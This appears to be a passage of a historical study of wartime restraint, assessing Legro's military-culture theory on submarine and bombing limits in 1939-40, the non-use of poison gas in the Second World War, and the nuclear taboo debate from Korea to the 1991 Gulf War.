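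At the end of the First World War, Churchill doubted that terrorising civilians could bring victory, and as late as 7 May 1940 he opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. By 8 July he was writing that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers could defeat Hitler. Legro attributes the change largely to the RAF's advice and the lack of other plans. But France had fallen in the meantime and Britain no longer had an army on the Continent, which might have changed Churchill's mind even without the RAF's influence. Culture seems to explain why Britain had a bomber force and a theory of how to win with it better than it explains why Churchill turned to them that summer.

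George Quester, who wrote on the history of air power, suggested that Churchill's motive may have been more calculating. The Luftwaffe was attacking RAF Fighter Command, on which Britain's survival depended, and bombing Berlin might provoke Hitler into attacking London instead. Hitler did switch to London, which gave Fighter Command time to recover. Legro finds this explanation plausible in hindsight but notes that there is little direct evidence. He also cites Sallagar's observation that Fighter Command was in much better shape on 24 August than two weeks later, so if Churchill was trying to relieve a crisis, he acted before it became acute.

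Sallagar himself gives less weight to the Berlin raids. In his account, the last identifiable limit on British bombing ended in May 1940, when the Cabinet stopped confining Bomber Command to strictly military targets. The Cabinet was alarmed by the crisis on the Western Front and by what it believed had happened in Rotterdam. Bomber Command then gradually moved towards bombing whole towns, because it flew at night and could not find small targets in the dark. When the Cabinet made breaking German civilian morale the main aim of the offensive in 1942, it was in effect approving what crews were already doing.

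This kind of drift is compatible with Legro's theory, since an air force less attached to bombing might have stopped the raids once it knew how often they missed. Sallagar gives a different reason the raids continued, which is that British leaders feared stopping would prolong the war and lead to more Allied deaths.

On 7 September Germany began its assault on London. The raids on Berlin gave Hitler an excuse, but Sallagar thinks he would have attacked anyway. He had repeatedly postponed the invasion of Britain and could not risk a failed landing, so he needed a way to abandon the plan without appearing to retreat. This is a problem for Legro's argument, because the Luftwaffe's beliefs had hardly changed since May. Those beliefs may explain why the Luftwaffe was slow to attack cities and poorly equipped to do so, but they did not stop Hitler from ordering the assault.

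### Seven cases and four theories

Legro scores the four theories on seven cases, counting the *Oxley* and the *Bremen* separately. The last two cases cover a series of gas accidents and suspected gas attacks, which both armies played down. In the table, "yes" means an unintended incident or escalation, and "no" means restraint held.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Culture | What happened |
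|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, submarines: *Oxley* | unclear | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| Britain, submarines: *Bremen* | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Germany, submarines: *Athenia* | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Britain, bombing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Germany, bombing | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Britain, gas | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Germany, gas | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
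| Correct predictions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | |

Military culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases, but the rival theories are weak. Traditional organisation theory predicts that something will go wrong every time, so it is right in the three cases where something did. A theory that always predicted that nothing would go wrong would be right in four cases, more than any of the theories except culture.

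Seven cases are also very few, and Legro chose and coded them himself, knowing how each had turned out. Some of the coding is debatable. He counts the *Oxley* as a "yes" although its sinking broke no limit. He scores the *Athenia* as a miss for friction, yet concedes in his text that the idea is hard to falsify and that Lemp may just have made a mistake. His "no" for German bombing covers Germany's response to the raids of May 1940 and would be hard to defend for the months after 7 September. If Murray is right about the Luftwaffe, the cultural explanation was wrong about that case too.

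The table also has no columns for usefulness, norms or fear of retaliation, which are most of the explanations that matter for restraint in general. Legro reasonably sets strategic calculation aside because he is studying outcomes that neither government wanted. A perfect score therefore shows that culture explains such outcomes better than three other theories do, but not that culture matters more than fear of retaliation.

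A comparison within each country is more persuasive than the score. In the first year of the war, Germany broke the limit at sea quickly and the one in the air slowly, while Britain did the reverse. Neither Hitler's character nor the nature of his regime can explain both Germany's speed at sea and its slowness in the air. Sallagar contrasts a British preference for moderation with the Nazi glorification of force, but that would lead us to expect Germany, not Britain, to answer a minor raid by attacking the enemy's capital. The beliefs of the separate services do fit the pattern.

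### Measuring the strength of a norm

In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro compared culture with norms. He proposed judging a norm's strength by three qualities observable before a war begins, to avoid explaining restraint by a strong norm and then citing the restraint as proof of the norm's strength. Specificity is how clearly the rule defines what it forbids and how well people understand it. Durability is how long the rule has been in force and how it has withstood challenges. Concordance is how widely governments accept the rule in their diplomacy and treaties. If norms drive behaviour, states should follow the highest-scoring rules most closely.

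The submarine rules look strong on these measures. They specified what a captain had to do before sinking a merchant ship, they were older than the submarine, and the major naval powers had reaffirmed them in 1936. The ban on gas was also clear, but the United States and Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. The norm against bombing civilians was the weakest of the three and still had no treaty.

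The war did not follow this order. The submarine rules began to fail on the first day, the limits on bombing lasted for months, and the ban on gas held between Britain and Germany to the end. A shared norm also does not easily explain why two countries that had accepted the same rule behaved differently. Legro concluded that military culture explained the pattern better, although he did not dismiss norms as irrelevant. Governments had at least recognised the limits and tried to keep them, and they might not have done so without the pre-war condemnation of these weapons.

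Legro's three measures of a norm's strength omit how difficult or dangerous the norm is to follow. The submarine rules were specific, but a crew had to surface to obey them, whereas an army could obey the ban on gas by leaving its gas shells in storage. A moderately strong norm that is easy to obey may well outlast a stronger one that puts crews in danger every day. A weapon's usefulness could then explain part of what Legro attributes to military culture, since a service that has built its plans around a weapon also loses the most by giving it up.

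### Whether culture is only geography

The British and German services partly support the objection that culture merely reflects a country's strategic position. Britain was an island that lived by sea trade, so its navy had good reason to belittle and condemn the submarine. Germany had the weaker surface fleet and an enemy that depended on imports. Germany also expected to fight its neighbours on land, so it wanted aircraft to help its army, while Britain hoped to use aircraft to strike an enemy across the sea without sending another large army to France.

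Legro answers that until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected its main opponent to be Japan, another island country dependent on shipping. Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific. Submarines would have been a cheaper means of blockade, but the navy never seriously considered using them that way. Its contempt for submarines also affected how it judged the threat to its own ships. It trusted ASDIC, its underwater detection device, to protect the battleships and did not test the device thoroughly enough to find its flaws, a mistake that geography alone would not have produced. Legro has no equally good answer for the air forces, whose doctrines matched their countries' positions rather closely.

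In *Culture Clash*, Desch (1998) reviewed cultural theories of security and judged that they may usefully supplement realism, which explains what states do by power and threats, but are unlikely to replace it. In the exchange that followed, which included Price and Desch, a critic replied that realism should face the same test and show that it does better in cases that are hard for it. Britain's neglect of submarines against Japan is one such case, and realism explains it poorly.

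The United States Navy's conduct is hard to explain by military culture. It ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. On Legro's theory, it should have been slow to break the rules because, like the Royal Navy, it had paid little attention before the war to using submarines against trade, even though it expected to fight Japan.

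## Poison gas in the Second World War: why the main powers withheld it

The ban on gas was the only one of the three limits Britain and Germany wanted in 1939 that lasted through the war between them. Few people had expected it to. Italy had gassed Ethiopian troops three years earlier, Japan was using gas in China, and many European civilians had trained to use gas masks. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1971) finds that every major power in 1939 suspected its enemies were ready to start a gas war, although none of them was. A similar suspicion had helped push Germany into using gas in 1915. This time it led governments to build up stocks for retaliation, and by 1941 or 1942 these were large enough for first use as well.

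### Stocks, masks and a German mistake

SIPRI estimates that the United States ended up with about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany with 70,000, Britain with 35,000 and Japan with 7,500. These figures overstate what the armies could have fired. Germany stored much of its agent in bulk and later ran short of shell casings. Its gas factories worked at only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity. A gas war would also have used up stocks quickly. In 1945, American planners wanted 32,000 tons of gas munitions for sixty days of retaliation against Japan, and estimated that first use would take four times as much.

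Britain had made enough gas masks for its whole population, but 25 million Germans still had none in 1945, and the Japanese government had handed out very few to civilians.

Germany had a great advantage in being the only power with nerve agents, but it did not know that it was alone. Its chemists had discovered the first ones, tabun and sarin, which are far deadlier than mustard gas. Allied intelligence largely dismissed reports of new German gases and confirmed that tabun existed only in April 1945, when troops captured the first weapons filled with it. The Germans, however, believed that others had nerve agents too. American publications had stopped mentioning research on insecticides, which are chemically related to nerve agents, and the Germans took this as a sign that the Americans had discovered them. In fact the Americans were hiding their work on the insecticide DDT. The Germans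 also mistook a new kind of charcoal in captured Allied masks for further evidence, and they knew that Soviet chemists in Kazan were experts in the relevant chemistry.

Germany therefore held back partly because it feared weapons that its enemies did not have. It had kept its own nerve agents secret, so they deterred nobody.

### Gas and armies on the move

In ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, the historian Bret Devereaux argues that gas is a poor weapon for a modern army, and he doubts that fear had much to do with withholding it. A mask and a protective suit cost less than a rifle, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. A ton of high explosive is therefore more effective than a ton of gas against well-equipped troops. Gas also hinders the army that uses it. The best armies of the Second World War attacked by moving faster than the defender could react,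 and ground covered in mustard gas slows both sides.

German testimony on the campaigns of 1939 to 1942 supports much of this. General Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that gas would have slowed the German advance into the Soviet Union and strained the army's supply lines to breaking point. Gas attacks also needed central planning, because the wind could carry the gas onto neighbouring units. But the German army relied on junior commanders to decide how to carry out a mission. In Poland and France, it also didn't have enough protective equipment for a gas war.

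Ochsner also feared retaliation, since an enemy who replied with mustard gas could have halted the German columns. A fast-moving army had little to gain from using gas and much to lose if the enemy used it, so German restraint in these years fits both limited usefulness and fear of retaliation. Ochsner's account of the later fight against Soviet partisans points more clearly to fear of retaliation. He thought gas would have worked well against men hiding in caves and bunkers, and would have saved German lives. The partisans could not have replied with gas themselves, but the high command refused to use it because that would have given the Allies an excuse to use gas on every front and perhaps against German cities.

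In the strongest part of his case, Devereaux doubts that conscience or fear of escalation would have kept Stalin from using an effective weapon when the German army was close to Moscow. Conscience does seem an unlikely reason, but Colonel Pozdnyakov, who ran the chemical service of a Soviet army corps until the Germans captured him in 1942, gave fear of retaliation as the main one. In his account, which SIPRI quotes, the Germans had overrun the forward gas stores, the retreating army had lost some of its masks, and discipline in using the rest had broken down. German retaliation with gas would have made the disorder worse. The Soviet command reportedly even stopped chemical units from laying smokescreens, in case the Germans mistook the smoke for gas. This is the view of one officer outside the high command, but it suggests that being close to defeat may give an army more reason to fear gas.

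### Accidents and false alarms

If fear of retaliation held armies back, a single apparent gas attack might have led them to use gas, and the German army faced several. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, which killed or injured several Germans. The German command correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Halder, the German army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident for propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, yet the high command concluded that there had been at most one stray bomb.

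The Allies were just as anxious to avoid a misunderstanding. On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari in southern Italy and hit the American supply ship *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. Gas spread through the water and over the town. Legro estimates that some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers died, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored letters, told doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms, and prepared a statement that they would use gas only in retaliation. In 1944 a German shell hit an Allied store of gas weapons at Anzio, on Italy's west coast, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German opponent that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him, although the only source for this story is one British official's recollection.

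Legro attributes these reactions to the culture of the two armies. Many British officers remembered gas from the First World War as a nuisance that had brought civilian chemists into their affairs. Development fell to the Director of Artillery, whose officers, Legro writes, seemed to care more for their horses than for technical equipment. The RAF had more use for gas but did not want to fund it from the money for explosives. In 1942 the chiefs of staff made Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, delete from an article his suggestion that Britain drop mustard gas on Germany. German officers disliked gas because it had failed to break the stalemate in the First World War and suited neither their tactics nor their idea of who should run a battle.

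An army that feared retaliation would also have played down such incidents, so most of them don't show whether culture or fear was the cause. Halder himself seems to have worried that publicity would start a gas war. Legro's best evidence comes from Asia. In 1942 the British Army preferred to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because a British response might bring Japanese gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Legro attributes this to a lasting aversion to gas. However, the chiefs refused on 28 June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when a gas war that began in Asia could have spread to a crowded beachhead in France.

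One false alarm fits badly with Legro's theory, which implies that the Germans would have looked for an innocent explanation before preparing a gas attack. In October 1943 British bombers set fire to Kassel and killed more than 5,000 people, most of whom suffocated. The bodies had turned such strange colours that the Germans at first assumed the RAF had dropped gas, and they began preparing to retaliate with gas. They stopped only when post-mortem examinations by German doctors showed that gas had not been used.

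### Landings in 1940 and 1944

Most of the objections to using gas do not apply to a defender facing a seaborne landing. The invaders are packed together on a narrow beach with nowhere to go, and they must carry ashore whatever protective gear they need. Because the defender knows where they will be, the wind and the invaders' speed matter much less.

In the summer of 1940 Britain prepared to defend its beaches with gas, mainly mustard gas sprayed from aircraft. Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of it, but SIPRI thinks that would have been enough against the first wave. Britain had ratified the Geneva Protocol and promised again in September 1939 to observe it. Yet SIPRI finds some evidence that Britain would have used gas if the Germans had gained a foothold, and the Germans expected it to. Neutral countries would probably have forgiven a country fighting for its survival. Germany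 had four times as many bombers as Britain and could have retaliated against British cities, but British civilians had gas masks and most German civilians did not.

Four years later the Germans were the defenders. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground troops in the Normandy landings, wrote that even a light sprinkling of long-lasting gas on Omaha Beach would have made his men lose their foothold there. The head of the American chemical warfare service thought heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. Germany did not use gas, although it had far more than Britain had in 1940.

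Usefulness alone doesn't explain why two armies in the same tactical position made different choices. The clearest difference between them was how the enemy could retaliate. By June 1944 the Allies controlled the air over Germany, and Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later testified that sensible army officers considered gas insane because it would have brought catastrophe on unprotected German cities. The comparison calls for some caution, because Britain never had to carry out its plan and ministers might have backed out at the last moment. Germany had also kept all its gas inside its own borders so that no local commander could start a gas war without permission. This made gas harder to use in Normandy, but the policy itself came from a fear of what might follow.

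### Churchill's request of July 1944

A week after the Normandy landings, Germany began to bombard London with V-1 flying bombs. British officials had already discussed gassing the launching sites, but General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, firmly opposed this because the aircraft were needed to support the invasion. In July Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas more broadly. It was "absurd to consider morality on this topic", he wrote to General Ismay, his chief military assistant, in a note quoted in The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War*, since everyone had used gas in the last war without complaint from the Church. He thought attitudes to gas had changed as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts.

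The chiefs said no. Their planners had considered whether gas might help the Allied armies break through if they got stuck in France or Italy. But the RAF did not want to carry gas in place of high explosive and incendiaries, because it regarded those as tried and effective and gas as neither. British planners had reached a similar view in 1943. Rear-Admiral Buzzard, who sat on the committee, recalled that gas would not have decided the bombing campaign against Germany, while German gas could have decided the battle on the Normandy beaches.

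This is the decision that Devereaux's argument explains best. The chiefs compared weapons and chose the one they thought worked better. Legro replies that the comparison was biased, because the bombing of Germany was achieving less than the RAF had promised and the RAF's beliefs kept it from noticing. Both may be right, since a staff can honestly judge a weapon useless after declining to develop it for twenty years. The moral rule seems to have had little direct influence on Churchill, but he asked his chiefs for their opinion instead of giving an order. A proposal to start gas warfare also needed a better military case than a proposal to drop more incendiaries.

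### Germany's collapse

Fear of retaliation should have stopped restraining Germany's leaders once they had nothing left to lose, and for some of them it did. In the autumn of 1944 Robert Ley, a chemist by training who ran the Nazi labour organisation, told Speer that Hitler had to use the new gas now. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, took the same view. Hitler suggested at a conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and that Britain and America might tolerate its use in the east. Nobody voiced agreement, and he dropped the subject. After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on the British.

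None of this led to an attack. Speer said at Nuremberg that he had diverted raw materials away from the gas factories and tried to talk Hitler out of using gas, but he was on trial for his life and had every reason to exaggerate his own part. Some historians think Hitler authorised gas in the last months and his officers did not carry out the order; others think he rejected it to the end. Hitler strongly disliked gas, apparently because British mustard gas had injured him in October 1918.

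In both accounts the generals resisted using gas, and their motives are easier to understand than Hitler's. They had soldiers in the field and families in the cities, and some of them expected to outlive the regime. A leader who has decided to die with his country cannot be deterred, but he needs other people to fire the shells. The army remained careful even in the final weeks. It gave chemical stocks priority on the few trains still running, so that they would not be captured or set off by accident. After a leak at a depot in April 1945 contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around, the army proposed telling the Allies where all its stores were, but Hitler refused.

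Germany was murdering Jews with gas in its camps throughout these years, so a general objection to killing people with gas cannot explain why it withheld the weapon on the battlefield. In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten retaliation in kind unless the killing stopped. As Moon recounts in *Pressing at the Limits*, the committee pointed out that Roosevelt had promised to answer any use of gas against the soldiers or civilians of the Allied nations. The United States never retaliated for the camps. In practice, the restraint that both sides observed applied only to the use of gas against enemy forces and cities.

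### Japan in China

Japan is the main exception. Its army began secretly making poison gas on the island of Okunoshima in 1929, and *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* reports that it used the gas extensively in the war against China. According to a history published by ABC-CLIO, Japan also used biological weapons against Chinese soldiers and civilians, but avoided using either type of weapon against American or British troops.

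Japan's Army General Staff could authorize the use of gas in China, but only the emperor could authorize it against a Western power. When the General Staff asked to use gas in the battle for the Mariana Islands in 1944, General Tojo, the prime minister, refused. That summer Japan pulled its gas weapons back from the front so that no desperate commander could provoke the Americans by using them.

Fear of retaliation can explain the difference, but law cannot, because Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol and so was not bound by it towards any of its enemies. China could not retaliate with gas, whereas the United States had enormous stocks and, after capturing the Marianas, had bombers within range of Japanese cities. The Japanese were so worried about American gas that they were reportedly ready to overlook small-scale use of it against their own troops. They also feared that the United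 States would retaliate against Japan if Germany started a gas war in Europe.

Other explanations fit some of the evidence. Gas was probably more effective against Chinese troops, who had little protection, and an army that could not get food to its men in New Guinea would have struggled to supply them with gas. Japanese leaders may also have felt that the rule against gas applied only between powers they saw as equals, much as European governments had in their colonies. But the care Japanese leaders took over a few stocks in 1944 is hard to explain unless they were afraid.

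The Allies did little to enforce the rule on China's behalf. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that the United States would treat gas attacks on China as attacks on itself, but it never retaliated. The historian Richard Overy, reviewing Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* in EuropeNow (2024), agrees with her that the Allies lacked firm proof. But there was more evidence than that suggests. *Special Series 16*, a wartime booklet by the American Military Intelligence Service, said that Japan had used gas in China many times on a limited scale. The War Department also kept a confidential file on the subject, which Wakabayashi published in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* after its release in 1984. How much proof a government requires depends partly on what it would have to do if it accepted the evidence.

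### Marshall's proposal

By 1945 the United States had less to fear from gas than any other country. No enemy could reach its cities, it had the largest stocks, and it was not a party to the Geneva Protocol. But Roosevelt hated gas and had promised in 1943 never to use it first. His chief military adviser, Admiral Leahy, said using it would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". Until Roosevelt died in April 1945, military planners assumed there was no point in proposing its use.

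The battles for Iwo Jima and Okinawa gave the Americans a reason to use gas. Japanese troops fought from deep caves and tunnels, and thousands of Americans died getting them out. Roosevelt is said to have personally rejected a plan to gas Iwo Jima, though historians have questioned whether the plan existed. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, favoured using gas on the caves of Okinawa and kept raising the idea with the Joint Chiefs afterwards. In May General Stilwell recommended considering it for the planned invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands. A week after the war in Europe ended, the chemical warfare service began tests on imitation caves in Utah, but they did not impress the general staff. The service also estimated that gas bombs dropped on Japan could cause five to ten million casualties.

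Marshall's position shows how a leader can abandon a taboo while believing he is doing right. A commander who broke the rule against gas for convenience would have been ashamed, but Marshall was weighing that rule against the lives of his soldiers, whom he also had a duty to protect. When two such values conflict, a leader has to sacrifice one of them. American troops were already burning men out of caves with flamethrowers, which made it harder to see what the rule was protecting. Leahy knew the same facts and still thought gas barbarous, so the conflict alone does not determine what a leader will choose.

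Many Americans seem to have felt the same pull. In a June 1945 poll, 40 per cent favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. Nine months earlier, 23 per cent had supported gassing Japanese cities, but the questions differed too much to prove that opinion had shifted. Overy finds a similar pattern in discussions among American, British and Canadian leaders, who abhorred gas but recognised that they might use it if they could call it necessary.

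Marshall later said that the United States had not used gas on Japan mainly because the British opposed it. Churchill feared that Germany would then gas England. That explains American restraint only until Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before the war ended. For those last months, SIPRI gives more weight to supply problems and to the danger that Japan would gas civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. The Americans still greatly overestimated Japan's stocks of gas. The atomic bomb ended the war before anyone had to decide whether to use gas in the planned invasion of Kyushu. President Truman does not seem to have shared Roosevelt's hatred of gas, and nobody can say what he would have chosen.

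### Why gas and not fire

American leaders who agonised over using gas had burned some 80,000 people to death in Tokyo in one night. Overy points out that the threat of retaliation in kind had not stopped either side from bombing cities in Europe. Fear of retaliation therefore doesn't explain why leaders were so afraid of retaliation with gas in particular.

Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, looks to the history of the prohibition to explain why armies withheld gas. Governments had banned gas shells in 1899, when no army had any to give up. After that, any use of gas was controversial, even against soldiers, while people objected to bombs and guns only when armies used them in certain ways, such as against civilians. Gas also killed few civilians in the First World War, which may have made them more afraid of it, because they never got used to it as they did to ordinary bombing. Price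 doubts that gas is simply more horrible than other weapons. Soldiers of the First World War disagreed about it. In *All Quiet on the Western Front* it is one misery among many, and the narrator finds tanks worse. In 1926 the American Legion, the main organisation of American veterans, called gas one of the most humane weapons of war.

Price accepts that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler, and he doesn't claim that the stigma decided what happened in 1944. But he thinks the usefulness of gas explains less than Devereaux claims, and he cites an American general who called gas the most promising weapon against Japanese caves.

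The stigma against gas probably mattered more before the war than during it. It left decisions about gas to presidents and prime ministers, and it discouraged officers from taking an interest. *The Rise of CB Weapons* concludes that the law had almost no direct influence on wartime decisions but helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon. Frederic Brown, who studied American policy, considered the armed services' failure to adopt gas a more important cause of restraint than fear of retaliation. If this is right, the reasons for restraint cannot be fully separated. Public disgust discouraged preparation, poor preparation made gas less useful, and officers who found it of little use had no reason to overcome their dislike of it. Still, disgust did not stop Germany and the United States from stockpiling gas in great quantities.

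People later cited the restraint of 1939 to 1945 as an argument against gas. When American senators discussed Iraq's gas attacks in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be especially reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used it. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* notes that nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

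## Nuclear weapons since 1945: deterrence, usefulness or taboo

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later and dropped another on Nagasaki three days after that. American leaders had argued for years about gas, but they spent little time on whether to use the atomic bomb at all. They had expected to drop it on Germany. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, and most of the people who knew about it then assumed that Japan would be the target. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of modern war.

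Under all four explanations, the Americans had little reason to hold back the atomic bomb in 1945. Japan could not retaliate in kind, and the bomb offered a chance to end the war without an invasion. The air force already believed in bombing cities. Unlike gas, the bomb was not subject to a norm against its use. In one survey after the war, 80 per cent of Americans supported the bombings.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains fairly well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten American cities. It does not explain why nuclear powers spared enemies who had no nuclear weapons. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Argentina had attacked a nuclear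 power, as if it expected Britain not to use its nuclear weapons.

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argues that a norm against nuclear weapons is a necessary part of the explanation, but not all of it. She tests this by searching American records for what she calls "taboo talk". If officials cared only about material factors, their papers would discuss stocks, targets and the danger of a wider war. If a norm mattered, some officials would call nuclear use wrong, and others would complain that public disapproval was limiting their options. Tannenwald counts both as effects of the norm, although only the first group shares it.

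### Korea

American forces in Korea faced possible defeat after North Korea's invasion in June 1950, and again after China entered the war that November. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could do little harm to the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless advised against using atomic weapons. They had few bombs, wanted to keep them for Europe, and saw few useful targets in Korea. They also worried that the bomb would frighten other enemies less if it failed to decide the battle.

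Other officers thought there were plenty of targets. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told General MacArthur, the commander in the field, that it thought so too, but that his forces were not ready for atomic warfare. Trials that autumn showed how hard it was to find large groups of enemy troops in time to bomb them. Tannenwald observes that officers generally saw good targets if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it. She suggests that President Truman's dislike of the weapon had slowed preparations for using it on the battlefield, which then made it look less useful. Something similar had happened with gas. But even if Truman had favored using the bomb, bomber crews in 1951 would have had trouble finding moving troops.

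Foreign opinion also worried the US government during the Korean War. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using it, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. Truman also refused to use an atomic bomb on a dam on the Yalu River, although the largest conventional bomb had barely scratched it. But in April 1951 General Ridgway, who had replaced MacArthur, received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

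Tannenwald's best evidence comes from Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, who wanted to get rid of the norm. By 1953 the United States had 1,187 bombs, up from 250 in 1949 by her figures, and some were small enough for the battlefield. Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "somehow or other the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" had to go. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". Both men spoke in secret and saw the norm as a nuisance, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

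The norm might not have prevented an atomic attack. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, then hit them in the open with atomic weapons. The plan was to take effect the following year, but China accepted terms within weeks. The norm may have given the talks time to succeed.

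### Vietnam

The Vietnam War is a harder test for the other explanations, because the United States lost it while holding thousands of nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials did fear that China would send troops and that the United States might then need nuclear weapons to stop them, though the Joint Chiefs considered this danger smaller than the politicians did.

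A 1966 study contradicts Bundy on usefulness. Four physicists, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, wrote *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department. They concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage. The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover, so the Americans would have needed many weapons to cut the supply routes. American forces were crowded into a few large bases and ports, which guerrillas could have destroyed in retaliation if the Soviet Union or China had given them nuclear weapons.

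The JASON study fits the usefulness and retaliation explanations, but it came too late to have caused the restraint. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had said in November 1964 that he "could not imagine a case" for considering nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He later recalled advising both Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first, and said he had thought first use was wrong. He and his colleagues had also been through the Berlin crisis of 1961, when, as Goddard and Larkin note, advisers gave Kennedy a four-phase escalation plan that ended in general nuclear war. That experience might have made them fear any nuclear explosion as a first step toward such a war, whether or not they thought it immoral.

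Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation research institute, tried to change such views. In 1965 he described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. One would set off a nuclear explosion above the battlefield to propel metal projectiles, which would have only conventional effects on the target. Cohen expected some interest, but the planners opposed every design, including one in which the explosion would take place in the United States. They seem to have objected to nuclear explosions as such, or at least to have expected everyone else to, since concern for civilians near the target cannot explain their opposition to that design. Cohen told the story years later to show how irrational his opponents were, so he may have made them sound more rigid than they were.

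In 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, General Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington closed it down because they feared a leak. Rumours spread anyway, and President Johnson was furious.

Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, had few moral objections to using nuclear weapons. His staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Nixon later said he had considered using nuclear weapons to end the war, while Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, denied that the government ever had. Tannenwald thinks Kissinger overstated his denial. If she is right, Nixon is an example of what Michaels calls self-deterrence, because he feared the reaction of Americans and foreign governments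 more than anything North Vietnam could do.

### The Gulf War of 1991

By the time the United States went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, senior officials hardly discussed nuclear weapons. President Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. When Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that".

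Tannenwald considers the desert a favourable place for small nuclear weapons, since they could have hit massed troops far from civilians. Powell writes in his memoirs that, despite his reply to Cheney, he had a few people work out the options. They found, however, that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell wrote that this settled any doubts he had about how impractical the weapons were.

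The United States was also winning without nuclear weapons, so the war shows little about what its leaders would have done if they had been desperate. Tannenwald answers that the country had good conventional alternatives partly because the stigma against nuclear weapons had encouraged governments to develop them. The stigma could plausibly have had that effect over forty years, but armies also want better conventional weapons for many other reasons.

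She points out that a strong rule against one kind of weapon may have made people less critical of others, much as the rule against gas had left armies free to use flamethrowers. The coalition dropped fuel-air explosives, whose blast officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon, and wrecked Iraq's electricity and water supplies. Many civilians later died of disease and lack of medical care.

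### Taboo or tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul agrees that something other than fear of the enemy held leaders back, but he calls it a "tradition of non-use" and thinks it rests largely on reputation. As Michaels points out, Paul limits self-deterrence to a state's worry that breaking moral or legal standards would damage its reputation. A leader with this worry also considers what precedent nuclear use would set. The longer the record of non-use lasts, the more a government has to lose by ending it.

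The dispute is partly about words, since Tannenwald herself says that the taboo was not fully robust and that Eisenhower and Nixon obeyed it without believing in it. But the two terms should predict different behaviour. Leaders bound by a taboo should hardly think about nuclear use, even when they badly need a victory, while leaders following a tradition can plan for it, threaten it and weigh it, and a large enough gain might persuade them. Most nuclear powers have kept the option of first use, which fits a tradition better. *Containing the Atom*, an essay in a student journal, makes the same point about Paul Nitze, an American official whom it credits with helping to build a high barrier against nuclear use, though he was willing to threaten nuclear retaliation.

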